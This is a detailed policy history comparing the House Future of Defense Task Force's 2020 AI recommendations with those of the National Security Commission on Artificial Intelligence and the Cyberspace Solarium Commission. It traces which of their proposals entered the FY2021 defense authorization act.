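# The Future of Defense Task Force and the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence

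## The task force and the commissions Congress created, 2018 to 2019

The Future of Defense Task Force was a group of four Democrats and four Republicans in the US House of Representatives who began studying in late 2019 how the Pentagon should prepare for the next 30 to 50 years. Their September 2020 report urged the United States to win an artificial intelligence race against China and to lead in writing a global treaty on AI. Its pages on AI cite a November 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Commission), a body of fifteen appointed experts chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Congress created the AI Commission in a 2018 law that also created the Cyberspace Solarium Commission (the Solarium Commission), which worked over the same period on a strategy against cyberattacks.

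### How a defense law creates a commission

Each year Congress passes a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), which sets US defense policy and authorizes military spending. Separate appropriations laws provide the money. Congress often also uses the act to reorganize agencies and order reports, as the Congressional Research Service noted in *FY2019 National Defense Authorization Act* (2018).

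Congress can set up a commission in one section of such an act by naming the subject, deciding who appoints the members, and setting the dates for the reports and for the commission's end. In *Congressional Commissions* (2026), the Congressional Research Service counted 174 commissions since 1989. It defines them as temporary, independent groups that Congress establishes and helps appoint, and that report to Congress. A policy commission can only make recommendations. Congress has no duty to respond to them, and critics complain that it mostly does not.

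Congress created the AI Commission in section 1051 and the Solarium Commission in section 1652 of the *John S. McCain National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2019* (2018), which became law on August 13, 2018.

### Three bodies with different powers

Congress told the AI Commission to consider how the United States could advance AI, machine learning and "associated technologies" to meet its security and defense needs. According to Judge Trevor McFadden (2019) in *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence*, the secretary of defense appointed two commissioners, the secretary of commerce appointed one, and the chairs and senior minority members of six congressional committees picked the other twelve. Congress paid for the work with $10 million of Pentagon money. Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, served as vice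 chair under Schmidt.

The commissioners could only advise. In *Memorandum Opinion* (2020), for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, McFadden found no sign that they could subpoena witnesses and no authority for them to make binding decisions. By then, Congress had extended the commission by a year beyond its original end in October 2020, with a final report due in March 2021.

The Solarium Commission had a narrower subject and better-placed members. Its task was to reach consensus on "a strategic approach to defending the United States in cyberspace", according to the law quoted in the Federal Times article *The US cyberspace commission is taking shape … slowly*. Congress asked it to weigh deterrence, international norms and "persistent engagement", meaning constant contact with adversaries in cyberspace. The commission was named after Project Solarium, in which President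 Eisenhower had teams argue for rival strategies toward the Soviet Union.

Four of the Solarium Commission's fourteen members were sitting legislators: Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher, who chaired it, Senator Ben Sasse, and Representative James Langevin. Four more were serving officials: the director of the FBI, the deputy secretaries of defense and homeland security, and the principal deputy director of national intelligence. The remaining six came from outside government. The Solarium Commission's legislators could introduce its proposals in Congress themselves, while the AI Commission had no sitting legislators and needed a sponsor for its proposals.

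Adam Smith, the Democratic chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, and Mac Thornberry, its senior Republican, set up the task force inside their committee without a statute, so it falls outside the Congressional Research Service's definition of a commission. Democrat Seth Moulton of Massachusetts and Republican Jim Banks of Indiana co-chaired it. The other Democrats were Susan Davis, Chrissy Houlahan and Elissa Slotkin; the other Republicans were Scott DesJarlais, Paul Mitchell and Michael Waltz. The Future of Defense Task Force (2020) described its mission as matching national resources to "next-generation threats". Its report, which it called a white paper, was not binding, but all eight members sat on the committee that drafts the House version of the NDAA.

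They also had ties to the Solarium Commission. Banks, DesJarlais and Waltz belonged to the House Subcommittee on Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities. Langevin chaired the subcommittee, which took testimony from King and Gallagher. Eric Snelgrove, a professional staff member, worked for both the subcommittee and the task force.

The task force held hearings on October 29, 2019 and February 5, 2020. Between the two, it received briefings on autonomous systems, biotechnology, cyber operations, AI and hypersonic weapons, as Banks recounted in the record of the February hearing, the House Armed Services Committee's *Supercharging the Innovation Base* (2022). All three witnesses at that hearing worked in industry. One of them, Raj Shah, who had earlier run the Pentagon office that buys from technology start-ups, asked for a tenfold increase in spending on such efforts. The task force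 recommended the same multiple in September, so its members were drawing on their own witnesses as well as on the AI Commission.

### The 2019 interim report

The AI Commission published its first substantial findings three months after the deadline Congress had set, but before the February hearing. Its *Interim Report* (2019) starts from rapid progress in AI and the return of competition between great powers, above all with China, which had declared its intent to lead the world in AI by 2030.

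The commissioners' central argument was that AI had reversed the Cold War pattern, in which government research produced technologies such as satellite navigation and the internet, and companies then built on them. With AI, companies and universities did the leading work, and the Pentagon had to buy it and fit it into systems that were sometimes decades old. The commissioners concluded that the United States was failing to turn its broad strength in AI into specific security advantages, and they blamed slow adoption more than weak science.

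They also chose to focus on "narrow" AI systems, built for particular tasks, rather than artificial general intelligence, a system able to perform all the intellectual tasks that people can. They called the date when that goal would be reached "widely debated", and reasoned that using narrow systems responsibly would prepare the country for greater machine autonomy later. This choice shaped their list of eight threats, which included disinformation, faster cyberattacks, accidents and the loss of nuclear stability if AI could track hidden weapons, but not artificial general intelligence.

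The commissioners agreed on seven principles:

- Global leadership in AI is a national security priority.
- Adopting AI for defense is urgent.
- Companies and government share responsibility for the nation's security.
- People remain essential, including skilled immigrants.
- Protection against foreign theft must leave free inquiry intact.
- Ethics and strategic necessity are compatible.
- American use of AI must reflect American values, including the rule of law.

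Some of these pull against each other, as the commissioners admitted in the case of openness and protection, where they saw "no easy answers".

They grouped their practical advice under five "lines of effort". They wanted federal research spending raised to several times its level at the time. Federal funding for computer science had risen 12.7 percent in five years, while the number of tenure-track positions in the field had grown by 118 percent. The National Science Foundation, the main federal funder of academic computer science, would have had to double its budget for basic AI research just to fund the best proposals it received.

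The second line was the use of AI in defense and intelligence, where the AI Commission gave an example of slow adoption. A program might take two weeks to write, but approval to share the necessary data could take more than six months, approval to run the program on an existing network another six months to a year, and each software update several months more. Officials told the commissioners that such approval rules, not technical obstacles, caused almost all delays. The Pentagon had created the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC) in June 2018 to spread the use of AI. But the commissioners cited a recent estimate of more than 600 active AI projects across the department, and found that its branches still ran such work largely under their own rules and budgets.

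On talent, they thought agencies already had most of the hiring powers they needed and were failing to use them. They proposed that the armed services treat coding like a foreign language, with proficiency tests and extra pay.

Protecting American technology was harder because anyone could download much of the underlying code, so the commissioners focused on hardware. Firms in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands made up about 90 percent of the chipmaking equipment industry, so the three allies could jointly control exports. The commissioners warned that if the United States acted alone, American firms would lose business and move research abroad, and rivals would still get the equipment. They also declined to endorse a general break with China in AI research, where the two countries shared students, investors and laboratories.

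The fifth line of effort was international cooperation. The commissioners proposed a network of partner countries that would share data and coordinate research. They also suggested talks with China and Russia on AI safety, including a possible understanding that no state would let AI authorize a nuclear launch. They were doubtful about formal arms control because they could not yet see what an agreement would cover or how anyone would verify it.

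The commissioners wrote that they were "not yet in a position to make final recommendations", to propose major reorganizations or to rank investments by cost. They instead offered "initial consensus judgments", some firmer than others. They said what the government should do about chipmaking equipment, but on nuclear launch they said only that they were considering the idea. They sent Congress firmer proposals in quarterly memos during 2020.

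### No consensus on autonomous weapons

A lethal autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The commissioners had not agreed on a view of such weapons and said they would hear different sides before trying to form one. Yet when they explained their principle on ethics, they worried that debate would "paralyze AI development". They argued that failing to develop AI raised as many ethical problems as deploying it, since reliable systems could protect American troops and reduce civilian casualties.

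The trade press focused more on the second passage than the first. Breaking Defense's *DoD Should Consider Truly Autonomous Weapons*, published the day after the release, pointed out that the commissioners never used the phrase "human in the loop", the Pentagon's usual assurance that a person keeps ultimate control. They also mentioned the department's own policy on autonomous weapons only in a single footnote. By then, ninety countries had called for negotiations toward some kind of ban on such weapons.

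The headline goes further than the text, in which the commissioners asked the United States to examine "concepts for AI-enabled autonomous operations", a category that includes unarmed reconnaissance. But the criticism about control is justified. The commissioners wrote that everyone wanted humans to "remain responsible for the outcomes" of AI systems, which leaves open whether a person must approve a strike beforehand. They also did not exempt weapons from their call for speed, although they had admitted having no common position on that one use.

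### Industry seats and closed meetings

Several commissioners held senior posts at companies with a stake in the advice. Safra Catz was chief executive of Oracle, Andrew Jassy ran Amazon's cloud business, Andrew Moore led AI at Google's cloud business, and Eric Horvitz directed Microsoft's research laboratories. All four companies sell cloud computing, and the commissioners called for "significant investments" in cloud and computing platforms for defense, and for making it easier to buy from commercial AI firms. Schmidt also chaired the Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory panel whose AI principles the commissioners commended.

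These appointments were defensible because Congress sets up commissions largely to obtain expertise it lacks, and in 2019 much of the expertise in AI was in these companies. Some of the advice also went against commercial interests, such as closer scrutiny of who buys American technology and what they use it for. This evidence does not show whether any commissioner favored an employer, so outsiders had good reason to want to see how the group reached its judgments, but in 2019 they could not.

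The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a nonprofit research organization, sued on September 27, 2019. Its *Complaint for Injunctive, Mandamus, and Declaratory Relief* (2019) accused the AI Commission of breaking two laws. The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to release existing records on request. The Federal Advisory Committee Act requires advisory bodies to announce their meetings, admit the public and publish their papers without waiting for a request. EPIC said the commission had held at least 13 meetings and received more than 100 briefings without publishing a notice, an agenda or minutes. All eight counts concerned openness, and none alleged a conflict of interest.

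Government lawyers replied that the commission only advised and so was not an "agency" under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). McFadden rejected this on December 3, 2019. Congress had called the commission an establishment "in the executive branch", the words FOIA uses to define an agency. Congress had also expressly exempted the Solarium Commission from FOIA in the same NDAA, so it could have exempted this commission too if it had wanted to.

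The government's lawyers then argued that an agency could not also be an advisory committee. On June 1, 2020, McFadden held that the commission was both. He again relied on the contrast with the Solarium Commission, which Congress had also exempted from the open-meetings law. As a fallback, the government argued that the commissioners were permanent part-time employees, since that law does not cover committees made up entirely of such staff. McFadden read the statute as making them temporary. EPIC lost its claims under the Administrative Procedure Act because that act covers only bodies with substantial authority of their own.

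These rulings depended on the wording of statutes, and McFadden did not find that the commissioners had hidden anything improper. The Solarium Commission could lawfully have done all its work in private.

In the preface to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's *Final Report*, the commissioners named transparency as one of their two guiding principles and cited five public sessions, more than 2,500 pages of released records and 700 pages of drafts posted for comment. They did not mention the lawsuit. When the case was settled in July 2021, EPIC (2021) maintained that the court had forced the commission to open up. The dates support EPIC's account, since the commission began handing over records in January 2020, after the first ruling, and held its first public meeting on July 20, seven weeks after the second, as EPIC recorded in *AI Commission Holds First Public Meeting*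 (2020).

The commission published its interim report, which the task force later cited, in November 2019, eight months before its first public meeting. McFadden had already refused EPIC's request for emergency access to the records, finding no irreparable harm. Readers had the commissioners' conclusions and a list of organizations they had consulted, but no minutes or drafts to check the conclusions against.

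## What the task force's September 2020 report took from the AI Commission

The task force drew on the AI Commission's 2019 interim report to explain why AI mattered to military and economic power. It cited no source for either of its two AI recommendations, and both differ from what the commission was proposing to Congress in 2020.

### The two recommendations on AI

The Future of Defense Task Force made fourteen recommendations, on subjects as far apart as national service and the retirement of old weapons, and put AI in the first two. Taking the Manhattan Project "as a model", it wrote, the United States "must undertake and win the artificial intelligence race". The country would do so by leading in the invention and use of AI and by setting standards for its public and private use. The members credited the Pentagon with spending more on AI and with creating the JAIC, but they thought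 "cultural resistance" was still holding back adoption. They asked Congress and the Pentagon for three measures:

- Require every major defense acquisition program, the legal category for the Pentagon's largest weapons purchases, to evaluate at least one AI or autonomous alternative before receiving funds.
- Require all new programs in that category to be "AI-ready" and to fit into the command networks that link the armed services.
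- Expand the Pentagon's powers to evaluate mature technologies that meet its needs, so that it can lower risk and cost and field equipment sooner.

Michèle Flournoy, a former under secretary of defense for policy, had given an example of such a comparison at the members' October 2019 hearing. She asked whether the Pentagon might do better to spend the money for one aircraft carrier on surveillance drones, refueling, electronic warfare and long-range weapons. The proposed rule would have forced officials to make the comparison but still let them buy the carrier. The members did not say who would judge the alternatives or what would make a program "AI-ready".

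Their other recommendation was a global treaty on AI, modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Geneva Conventions. Democracies would lead the drafting. The treaty would cover civilian and military uses, establish accountability, promote collaboration and transparency, ensure fairness and limit harmful uses. It would also set an international code of ethics and protect privacy. Governments could amend it as the technology advanced. The stated goal was for all nations to sign, especially those developing and using AI.

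### What the footnotes show

The task force's recommendations have no footnotes. Its evidence chapters have 234 footnotes, five of which cite the interim report. Four are on a single page about AI, and the fifth is in a chapter on how the military plans to fight.

On the AI page, the members called the interim report "highly robust" and quoted a passage in which the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence argued that world leadership depends on a productive economy, which depends on innovation, which will depend on AI. The quotation is accurate except at the start, where the commissioners wrote that "the development of AI" would shape the future of power. The task force dropped the first three words without marking the cut, but the omission hardly affects the meaning. Earlier on the page, the members had paraphrased the end of the same passage, listing the same seven fields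 that AI would advance, from commerce to national defense, in the same order.

The task force added its own, stronger claim that whichever nation wins the AI race will hold a "perhaps insurmountable" military and economic advantage. That sentence has no footnote, and the passage the task force quoted from the commission mentions neither a race nor a lead that rivals could never close. The commissioners were also less certain than the task force implied by calling their analysis "unequivocal". They recalled two earlier "AI winters", when research funding fell after disappointing results, and compared themselves to Americans in the late 19th century trying to predict how electricity would affect war and society.

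The task force's closest unquoted borrowing is about "algorithmic warfare", the idea that AI systems on each side will fight at speeds people cannot match. The task force cited the Commission's interim report at the end of its paragraph, but readers cannot tell from the footnote alone how closely the wording follows the report's.

| Point | AI Commission, November 2019 | Task force, September 2020 |
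|---|---|---|
| The contest | Will "pit algorithms against algorithms" | Will "pit algorithms against algorithms" |
| What decides it | "the speed and accuracy of knowledge and action" | "information and the speed of decisions" |
| What matters less | "force size, levels of armament, or the range of weapon systems" | "the size of opposing forces or the range of armament" |
| Who gains | Those with better data, connectivity, computing power, algorithms and system security | Those with better data, computing power, information security and connectivity |
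| What it requires | New ways of fighting, new forms of organization, and decision-makers trained to understand AI | New ways of fighting, and equipment |

The commissioners attributed the forecast to others, writing that "some believe" AI will bring such an era. The task force made the forecast itself, qualifying it only with "likely". It also dropped the mention of accuracy and listed equipment in place of organization and training. The task force used the same term on its AI page, where it concluded that the United States had to invest heavily in both offensive and defensive AI.

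Another footnote supports a looser paraphrase that omits the limits the commissioners described. The task force wrote that machines would "soon" surpass people in speed, in analyzing large data sets and in recognizing patterns. The commissioners had said that machines already matched or beat people in "a growing but still limited set of areas", but were far inferior at common sense and at applying lessons from one task to another.

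The task force may not have borrowed every point it shares with the Commission. Both warned that democracies as well as China were using AI for surveillance, but the task force cited the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace for this. It cited a newspaper for China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030.

### Few direct contacts

The co-chairs thanked Robert Work, the AI Commission's vice chair, in their acknowledgements, but identified him only as a former deputy secretary of defense, so this is not evidence that he spoke for the commission. They also quoted Eric Schmidt, who later led the commission, as saying that the private sector, not government, was developing the technologies that mattered most to modern weapons. Schmidt said this to the House Armed Services Committee in April 2018, four months before Congress created the commission.

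The task force lists none of the fifteen commissioners among its briefers or hearing witnesses. Its briefer on military AI was apparently Lieutenant General John Shanahan, the director of the JAIC. Other briefers included Michael Brown, who ran the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, and Elsa Kania, a researcher on the Chinese military.

The House Subcommittee on Intelligence and Emerging Threats and Capabilities heard testimony from the AI Commission on September 17, 2020. At least half of the task force's members sat on that subcommittee, including Houlahan, Banks, DesJarlais and Waltz. The hearing probably had little effect on the text of the task force's report, which the co-chairs dated September 23, six days later. Their subcommittee work had already given these members a reason to follow the commission, but the task force cited nothing that the commission published after November 2019.

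### A model that the commissioners had set aside

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had written in its interim report that "AI is not hidden in a top secret Manhattan Project," referring to the secret government program that built the first atomic bombs. The commissioners meant that the United States could not claim surprise if it lost its lead, because companies and rival states were working largely in the open.

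This does not directly contradict the task force, whose members seem to have been thinking of the Manhattan Project's scale more than its secrecy. Elsewhere in their report, they used the project to illustrate what government research money had achieved and what immigrant scientists had contributed. The commissioners also wanted the country to show the "national will" of earlier crises.

Still, the Manhattan Project model fits badly with the task force's evidence. The government ran that project and was the only customer for its product, but the members accepted that private industry now led in research and development, and they wanted the Pentagon to become a better customer of commercial firms. They did not propose the wartime project's distinctive features, such as a single director, a dedicated budget or new laboratories. The three measures they attached to the recommendation would change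 how the Pentagon evaluates and buys weapons.

### Goals and offices

By September 2020 the AI Commission had sent Congress two quarterly memos, in March and July, that turned its preliminary judgments into specific proposals. *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020) set out most proposals as separate actions for Congress and for the executive branch, with a funding table and draft legislation attached. *Second Quarter Recommendations* added longer-term plans for the federal workforce, export controls and diplomacy. Another report came out in October, too late for the task force to use.

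| Subject | AI Commission, March and July 2020 | Task force, September 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Research money | About $1 billion more for civilian AI research in fiscal year 2021, for a total of $2 billion; $25 million for the first year of a shared national computing and data resource | At least 1 percent of GDP for basic government-supported research in all fields; 3.4 percent of the defense budget for science and technology; a tenfold increase for offices that link the military with innovative firms |
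| Talent | $20 million each for AI training at the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security; interim top secret clearances within 30 days; a part-time digital reserve corps; a national digital academy | Special visas and scholarships for foreign scientists and engineers; security vetting from graduate school; better pay; support for two named bills |
| Pentagon organization | A JAIC director of three-star rank who answers to the secretary of defense; a steering committee on emerging technology | An AI or autonomous alternative for every major program; no change to the JAIC |
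| Microelectronics | $500 million for a chip research program that was receiving $250 million to $300 million a year; $597 million for secure chips; limits on exports of chipmaking equipment | A supply chain intelligence center; incentives to bring manufacturing home; no recommendation specific to chips |
| Ethics | Training, record-keeping that makes AI systems auditable, an expert body to brief the government, and practical guidance for agencies | A code of ethics and privacy protections within a global treaty |

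The research figures cover different things. The task force's 1 percent would have been roughly $200 billion a year across all the sciences, and its report does not say how much should go to AI. The AI Commission counted only AI research outside the Pentagon, for which the administration had requested $973 million in fiscal year 2020. It proposed doubling this funding as the first of several increases, because the commissioners did not want to give the field more money than it could use well. The largest shares of the increase would go to the National Science Foundation ($450 million) and the Department of Energy ($300 million). The foundation had spent $165 million on core AI research in 2018 and turned down another $185 million in highly rated proposals. The commissioners put off setting a figure for the Pentagon's own AI research until they had studied how the Pentagon set priorities.

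Both groups wanted more technical staff, but the task force emphasized supply, whereas the commissioners had emphasized hiring in March. The task force noted that foreign-born students had earned 44 percent of American doctorates in science and engineering in 2017, and it endorsed a bill to help such graduates stay and work on critical defense technologies. Personnel offices had told celebrated programmers that they were underqualified, and a 19-year-old with a proven record in AI could join only at a junior pay grade. The commissioners wanted technical experts to choose their own colleagues based on samples of their work. They also wanted each major government laboratory to hire at least ten professors part-time, partly so that they would tell their students about government work. The two groups largely agreed on clearances, since the commissioners also wanted students on government scholarships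 to start the process at least a year before graduating.

The two groups differed most clearly on Pentagon organization. Both blamed the department's culture, among other things, for slow adoption, but the task force proposed a rule for each large purchase, while the commissioners wanted to put senior officials in charge. At the time, the JAIC's director reported through the Pentagon's chief information officer. The commissioners wanted the director to report to the secretary of defense, who could delegate the role to the deputy secretary. They cited the precedent of the Strategic Capabilities Office, another Pentagon innovation group, which had benefited from a direct line to the deputy secretary. Congress had recently moved that office back under the deputy secretary. The commissioners also wanted a three-star officer with operational experience to keep running the JAIC, because such an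 officer could deal with the armed services at a senior level.

Three officials would have chaired the proposed steering committee: the second-ranking officials of the Pentagon and of the national intelligence director's office, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee was to identify threats from new technology, direct money to experiments and change existing programs. Holders of the same three posts had led a similar panel from 2014 until the Pentagon dissolved it in 2018. The commissioners therefore asked Congress to write the new committee into law so that it would survive changes of leadership.

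In July the AI Commission proposed adding a secret technology annex to the National Defense Strategy, the Pentagon's main planning document, and using AI in all major military exercises. These proposals would have filled a gap in the task force's purchasing rule, because officials cannot judge an autonomous alternative well if no unit has tried one. The purchasing rule would have applied to every large program, including those whose managers might ignore a committee. The two approaches could have worked together, but nobody at the task force connected them.

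The task force treated chips as one part of a general supply problem that the COVID-19 pandemic had exposed. The commissioners gave chips their own section in March, because advanced AI needs powerful chips and the United States had no plant that could make the most advanced ones securely at scale. A plant for the government alone would have cost about $20 billion. The commissioners favored a cheaper plan from the intelligence agencies, in which a private firm would make the basic layers of a chip on its commercial line and finish the sensitive layers on a secure one. As a start, they asked for a survey of possible sites. In July they proposed working with the Netherlands and Japan to keep the most advanced chipmaking equipment from China. The task force shared one idea with the commissioners in this area. Both wanted the committee that reviews foreign investment for security risks to have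 a stronger role and to look harder at investments in AI.

The task force mostly set goals on AI, though on other subjects it made specific proposals, including a new regulator with power to fine defense contractors for weak cybersecurity and a supply chain center under the director of national intelligence. It probably took this approach to AI because it worked differently from the AI Commission. The commission had its own staff and a single subject, and because none of its members were legislators, it had good reason to give Congress finished legislative text. The task force covered all of defense policy. Its members could draft laws themselves later, and they described their report as the beginning of a conversation.

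### A global treaty or cooperation among allies

The treaty is the task force's clearest departure from the AI Commission, whose members doubted in 2019 that anyone could yet define or verify a formal arms control agreement on AI. In March 2020 the AI Commission proposed starting with the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A senior American official would assess what each country did well in AI and convene a working group on sharing data, buying equipment and making systems work together. NATO members and other allies would join the assessment later. This plan was meant to strengthen friendly countries, while the treaty was meant to bind rivals as well.

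The task force wanted a treaty as well as closer ties with the Five Eyes and NATO. Its main reason for the treaty was surveillance. The members thought AI was unique among new technologies in its ability to "attack democracy", and they worried that China was exporting tools for watching citizens. They singled out the loss of personal liberty as the danger that made a global agreement necessary.

That purpose makes the treaty harder to achieve. Protecting privacy worldwide would require China to give up practices that the task force believed were central to its system of government, and the members suggested nothing to offer China in return. They also did not discuss verification. Their three models work differently. The Geneva Conventions govern how armies treat people, the Chemical Weapons Convention bans a type of weapon and provides for inspections of chemical plants, and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation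 Treaty limits which states may have nuclear weapons. Inspectors can look for chemical stocks or enriched uranium, but they would struggle to track algorithms that, as the commissioners had pointed out, anyone could obtain.

There is a case for a treaty even if these problems can't all be solved at once. The Geneva Conventions set standards of conduct without routine inspections, and a code of ethics for AI could begin the same way. The AI Commission had argued that the United States needed to lead in using AI to shape international norms. The task force reasoned similarly when it paired winning the race with setting the standards. It did not consider whether a race to deploy AI would make rivals less willing to accept limits, although the commissioners had warned in 2019 that some countries might adopt AI before it was safe.

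The members were least definite about lethal autonomous weapons. They wrote that such weapons could spare civilians by identifying targets more accurately, or could kill indiscriminately on "a new and horrific scale". They noted that about 25 countries wanted a ban, which the United States opposed, and that the Pentagon's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" could be interpreted broadly. On this subject they cited the Pentagon, the State Department and the Congressional Research Service, but not the AI Commission, which had not yet agreed on a position. They asked lawmakers to weigh the moral and legal questions, and left open whether the treaty they proposed would restrict these weapons.

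## The Solarium Commission, other panels of 2020 and the defense law that followed

The Solarium Commission published its strategy on March 11, 2020, six months before the task force reported. The two groups made several similar proposals on cyber defense, but the task force did not name the Solarium Commission in its report. Congress enacted many of the Solarium Commission's and the AI Commission's proposals in the NDAA for fiscal year 2021. The House had passed its version in July, two months before the task force finished its work.

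### Layered cyber deterrence

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's *CSC Final Report* (2020) starts from the view that America's rivals did not fear retaliation for attacks that fell short of war. The commissioners wrote that rivals expected a response if they cut off power to a major city, but not if they stole designs, planted malware in infrastructure or interfered in elections. The report describes NotPetya to show how far one attack could spread. Russian operators released the malware in Ukraine in June 2017, and it disabled systems at shipping and pharmaceutical companies around the world, reached a Russian oil company, and caused losses estimated at up to $10 billion.

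The commission set up three teams, as Eisenhower had done, and gave each a rival strategy. One relied on disrupting attackers and making them pay, another on defense, and the third on international norms. The teams held more than 300 interview sessions over five months, outside critics challenged their drafts, and the commissioners tested each strategy against a fictional cyber campaign. They then combined all three into "layered cyber deterrence":

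- Shape behavior by building a coalition that enforces norms through sanctions, prosecutions and diplomacy.
- Deny benefits by securing networks and preparing to recover quickly, so that attackers gain less.
- Impose costs by keeping a credible ability to retaliate, with or without military force.

The commissioners gave priority to denying benefits to attackers. They also adopted "defend forward", a Pentagon concept under which American forces watch attackers' operations and disrupt them before they reach American networks.

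The Solarium Commission made more than 75 recommendations, and HSToday counted 57 legislative proposals among them. The commissioners wanted a Senate-confirmed National Cyber Director in the White House, new House and Senate committees on cybersecurity, and more money and authority for the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the civilian agency that helps protect federal networks and critical infrastructure. They also wanted a plan for restarting the economy after a major attack, and legal liability for companies that left known flaws in their products unpatched. They could not agree on end-to-end encryption, which protects private messages but can also keep police from reading them even with a warrant, so they settled for a statement of principles.

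### What the Solarium Commission wrote about AI

AI had a small part in the strategy. In a short passage on how it might affect cybersecurity, the commissioners described a 2016 contest run by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), in which supercomputers searched for flaws in one another's software while repairing their own. They thought the contest showed that automated defenders could find and fix weaknesses much faster than people alone. They also warned of "a new arms race", because China was investing heavily and even extremist groups were exploring freely available algorithms.

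The Solarium Commission referred readers to the AI Commission for more on that competition. It also quoted the AI Commission's 2019 interim finding that federal funding for AI research had "not kept pace" with AI's potential or with competitors' investments. On that basis, it asked Congress for consistent research funding but named no amount. The task force cited the same interim report six months later, so both groups were partly repeating the AI Commission when they called AI a strategic priority.

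The Solarium Commission was less hopeful about treaties than the task force was. The commissioners wrote that traditional arms control is hard to coordinate and harder to enforce because states do not have exclusive control of cyber weapons. They wanted a national privacy law enforced by the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress could pass without China's consent. The task force hoped to protect privacy worldwide through its AI treaty.

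### Three similar proposals on cyber defense

The closest match in wording is the National Supply Chain Intelligence Center, which the Future of Defense Task Force wanted to place under the director of national intelligence. In March the Solarium Commission had made the less definite proposal that an existing supply chain task force in the director's office explore how intelligence agencies could share warnings with private companies. It first asked for a center of that name in October, in *Building a Trusted ICT Supply Chain* (2020), where ICT stands for information and communications technology. According to GovCIO Media's *Cyberspace Solarium Commission Calls for Cohesive IT Supply Chain*, the center was the commissioners' "biggest ask", and they would have accepted either a new body or an existing one.

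The October paper came out almost four weeks after the task force's report, so the task force cannot have copied the name from the published version. There is also no evidence that the Solarium Commission took it from the task force. Both may have taken it from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the government. *Deliver Uncompromised* (Nissen, Gronager and colleagues, August 2018) set out a strategy for securing military supply chains. It proposed, among other things, a "whole-of-government national supply chain intelligence center", according to MeriTalk's *MITRE Citing High Risk Urges Sweeping DoD Action on Supply Chain Security*.

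The task force wanted production at home, while the Solarium Commission wanted an industrial strategy for communications technology that counted allied factories as trusted suppliers. The commission's precedent was Sematech, a consortium of American chipmakers that received $500 million in federal money over five years, beginning under the Reagan administration, to catch up with Japan.

The task force was stricter with defense contractors than the Cyberspace Solarium Commission was. Its proposed regulator would inspect contractors regularly and fine them for negligence. The commission preferred to work through contracts, which would require companies to join a program for sharing threat intelligence and to let the Pentagon or an approved firm search their networks for intruders. This would have given the government more information about attacks than the task force's plan. Requirements would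 vary with a company's cybersecurity maturity, because small subcontractors had less to spend and could give attackers a way in. The commissioners also worried that the Pentagon lacked a complete picture of its suppliers.

The task force covered the third proposal in a single sentence, asking for a stronger partnership between CISA and US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, especially in responding to incidents. The Solarium Commission identified CISA's inadequate facilities, lack of money and limited cooperation from other agencies as obstacles. It also reported that Cyber Command had begun publishing malware samples to help companies protect themselves, but had frustrated them by coordinating the timing poorly. The commissioners proposed a stronger joint center and a planning cell at CISA, a shared system for threat data, and a one-year review of how federal cyber centers worked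 together.

The citations do not show that the task force borrowed any of this. Both groups mentioned Iranian attacks on American banks, for example, but the task force cited a National Public Radio story. On a different point, both cited a 2018 review in which the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, examined cyber weaknesses in major weapons.

### Three more House efforts in late 2020

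House Republicans released their China Task Force's report on September 30, one week after the Future of Defense Task Force reported. Michael McCaul of Texas chaired the group, which Democrats had declined to join. Its members wanted the defense budget to grow by at least 3 to 5 percent a year after inflation. They also proposed doubling federal funding for basic science and technology research over ten years, with more money and better coordination for AI.

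The House Intelligence Committee published a redacted summary of its review, *The China Deep Dive*, on the same day. The review concluded that intelligence agencies had not adapted well enough to China after two decades of focusing on terrorism. The committee asked them to make better use of public information and recruit more people with technical skills. These requests bear on defense AI only indirectly, through the agencies' ability to follow Chinese technology and sort large amounts of data, and the committee proposed no rules for weapons.

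In December, the House adopted a nonbinding resolution on the principles of a national AI strategy, sponsored by Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, and Robin Kelly, an Illinois Democrat. On defense, they emphasized teamwork between people and machines, trustworthy systems and the Pentagon's existing ethical principles for AI. They also favored close work with allies, selective cooperation with China and Russia, and targeted export controls. This was closer to the AI Commission's approach than to the task force's treaty, because it allowed limited talks with rivals without requiring a global agreement.

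### What Congress enacted

Four AI commissioners spoke at the House hearing on September 17. In their *Joint Written Testimony*, Schmidt, Work and colleagues (2020) counted more than 80 recommendations so far and named those they most wanted to become law. They cited sections of the House bill that already covered the JAIC's reporting line, a steering committee on emerging technology, a task force to plan a national AI research resource, and support for semiconductors. The House had also voted in July to create a National Cyber Director, while the Senate's bill called only for a study of the idea.

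| Provision | Proposer | Final section | What Congress enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAIC's reporting line | AI Commission | 232 | The JAIC moves under the deputy secretary of defense |
| Steering committee on emerging technology | AI Commission | 236 | The secretary of defense may set one up |
| Task force to plan a national AI research resource | AI Commission | 5106 | The National Science Foundation and the White House science office must set one up |
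| Semiconductor support | Sponsors of the CHIPS for America Act, endorsed by the AI Commission | 9901 to 9908 | Grants for chip plants and new research programs, but no money for them yet |
| National Cyber Director | Solarium Commission | 1752 | A Senate-confirmed director in the Executive Office of the President |

The House passed its bill two months before the task force's report came out, so the report cannot have been the reason the House included these five provisions. Negotiators from the two chambers worked on the final text until December and could have read the report, but none of the five was among its fourteen recommendations. The law also left out the task force's two main ideas on AI, which were its rule for major weapons purchases and the global treaty.

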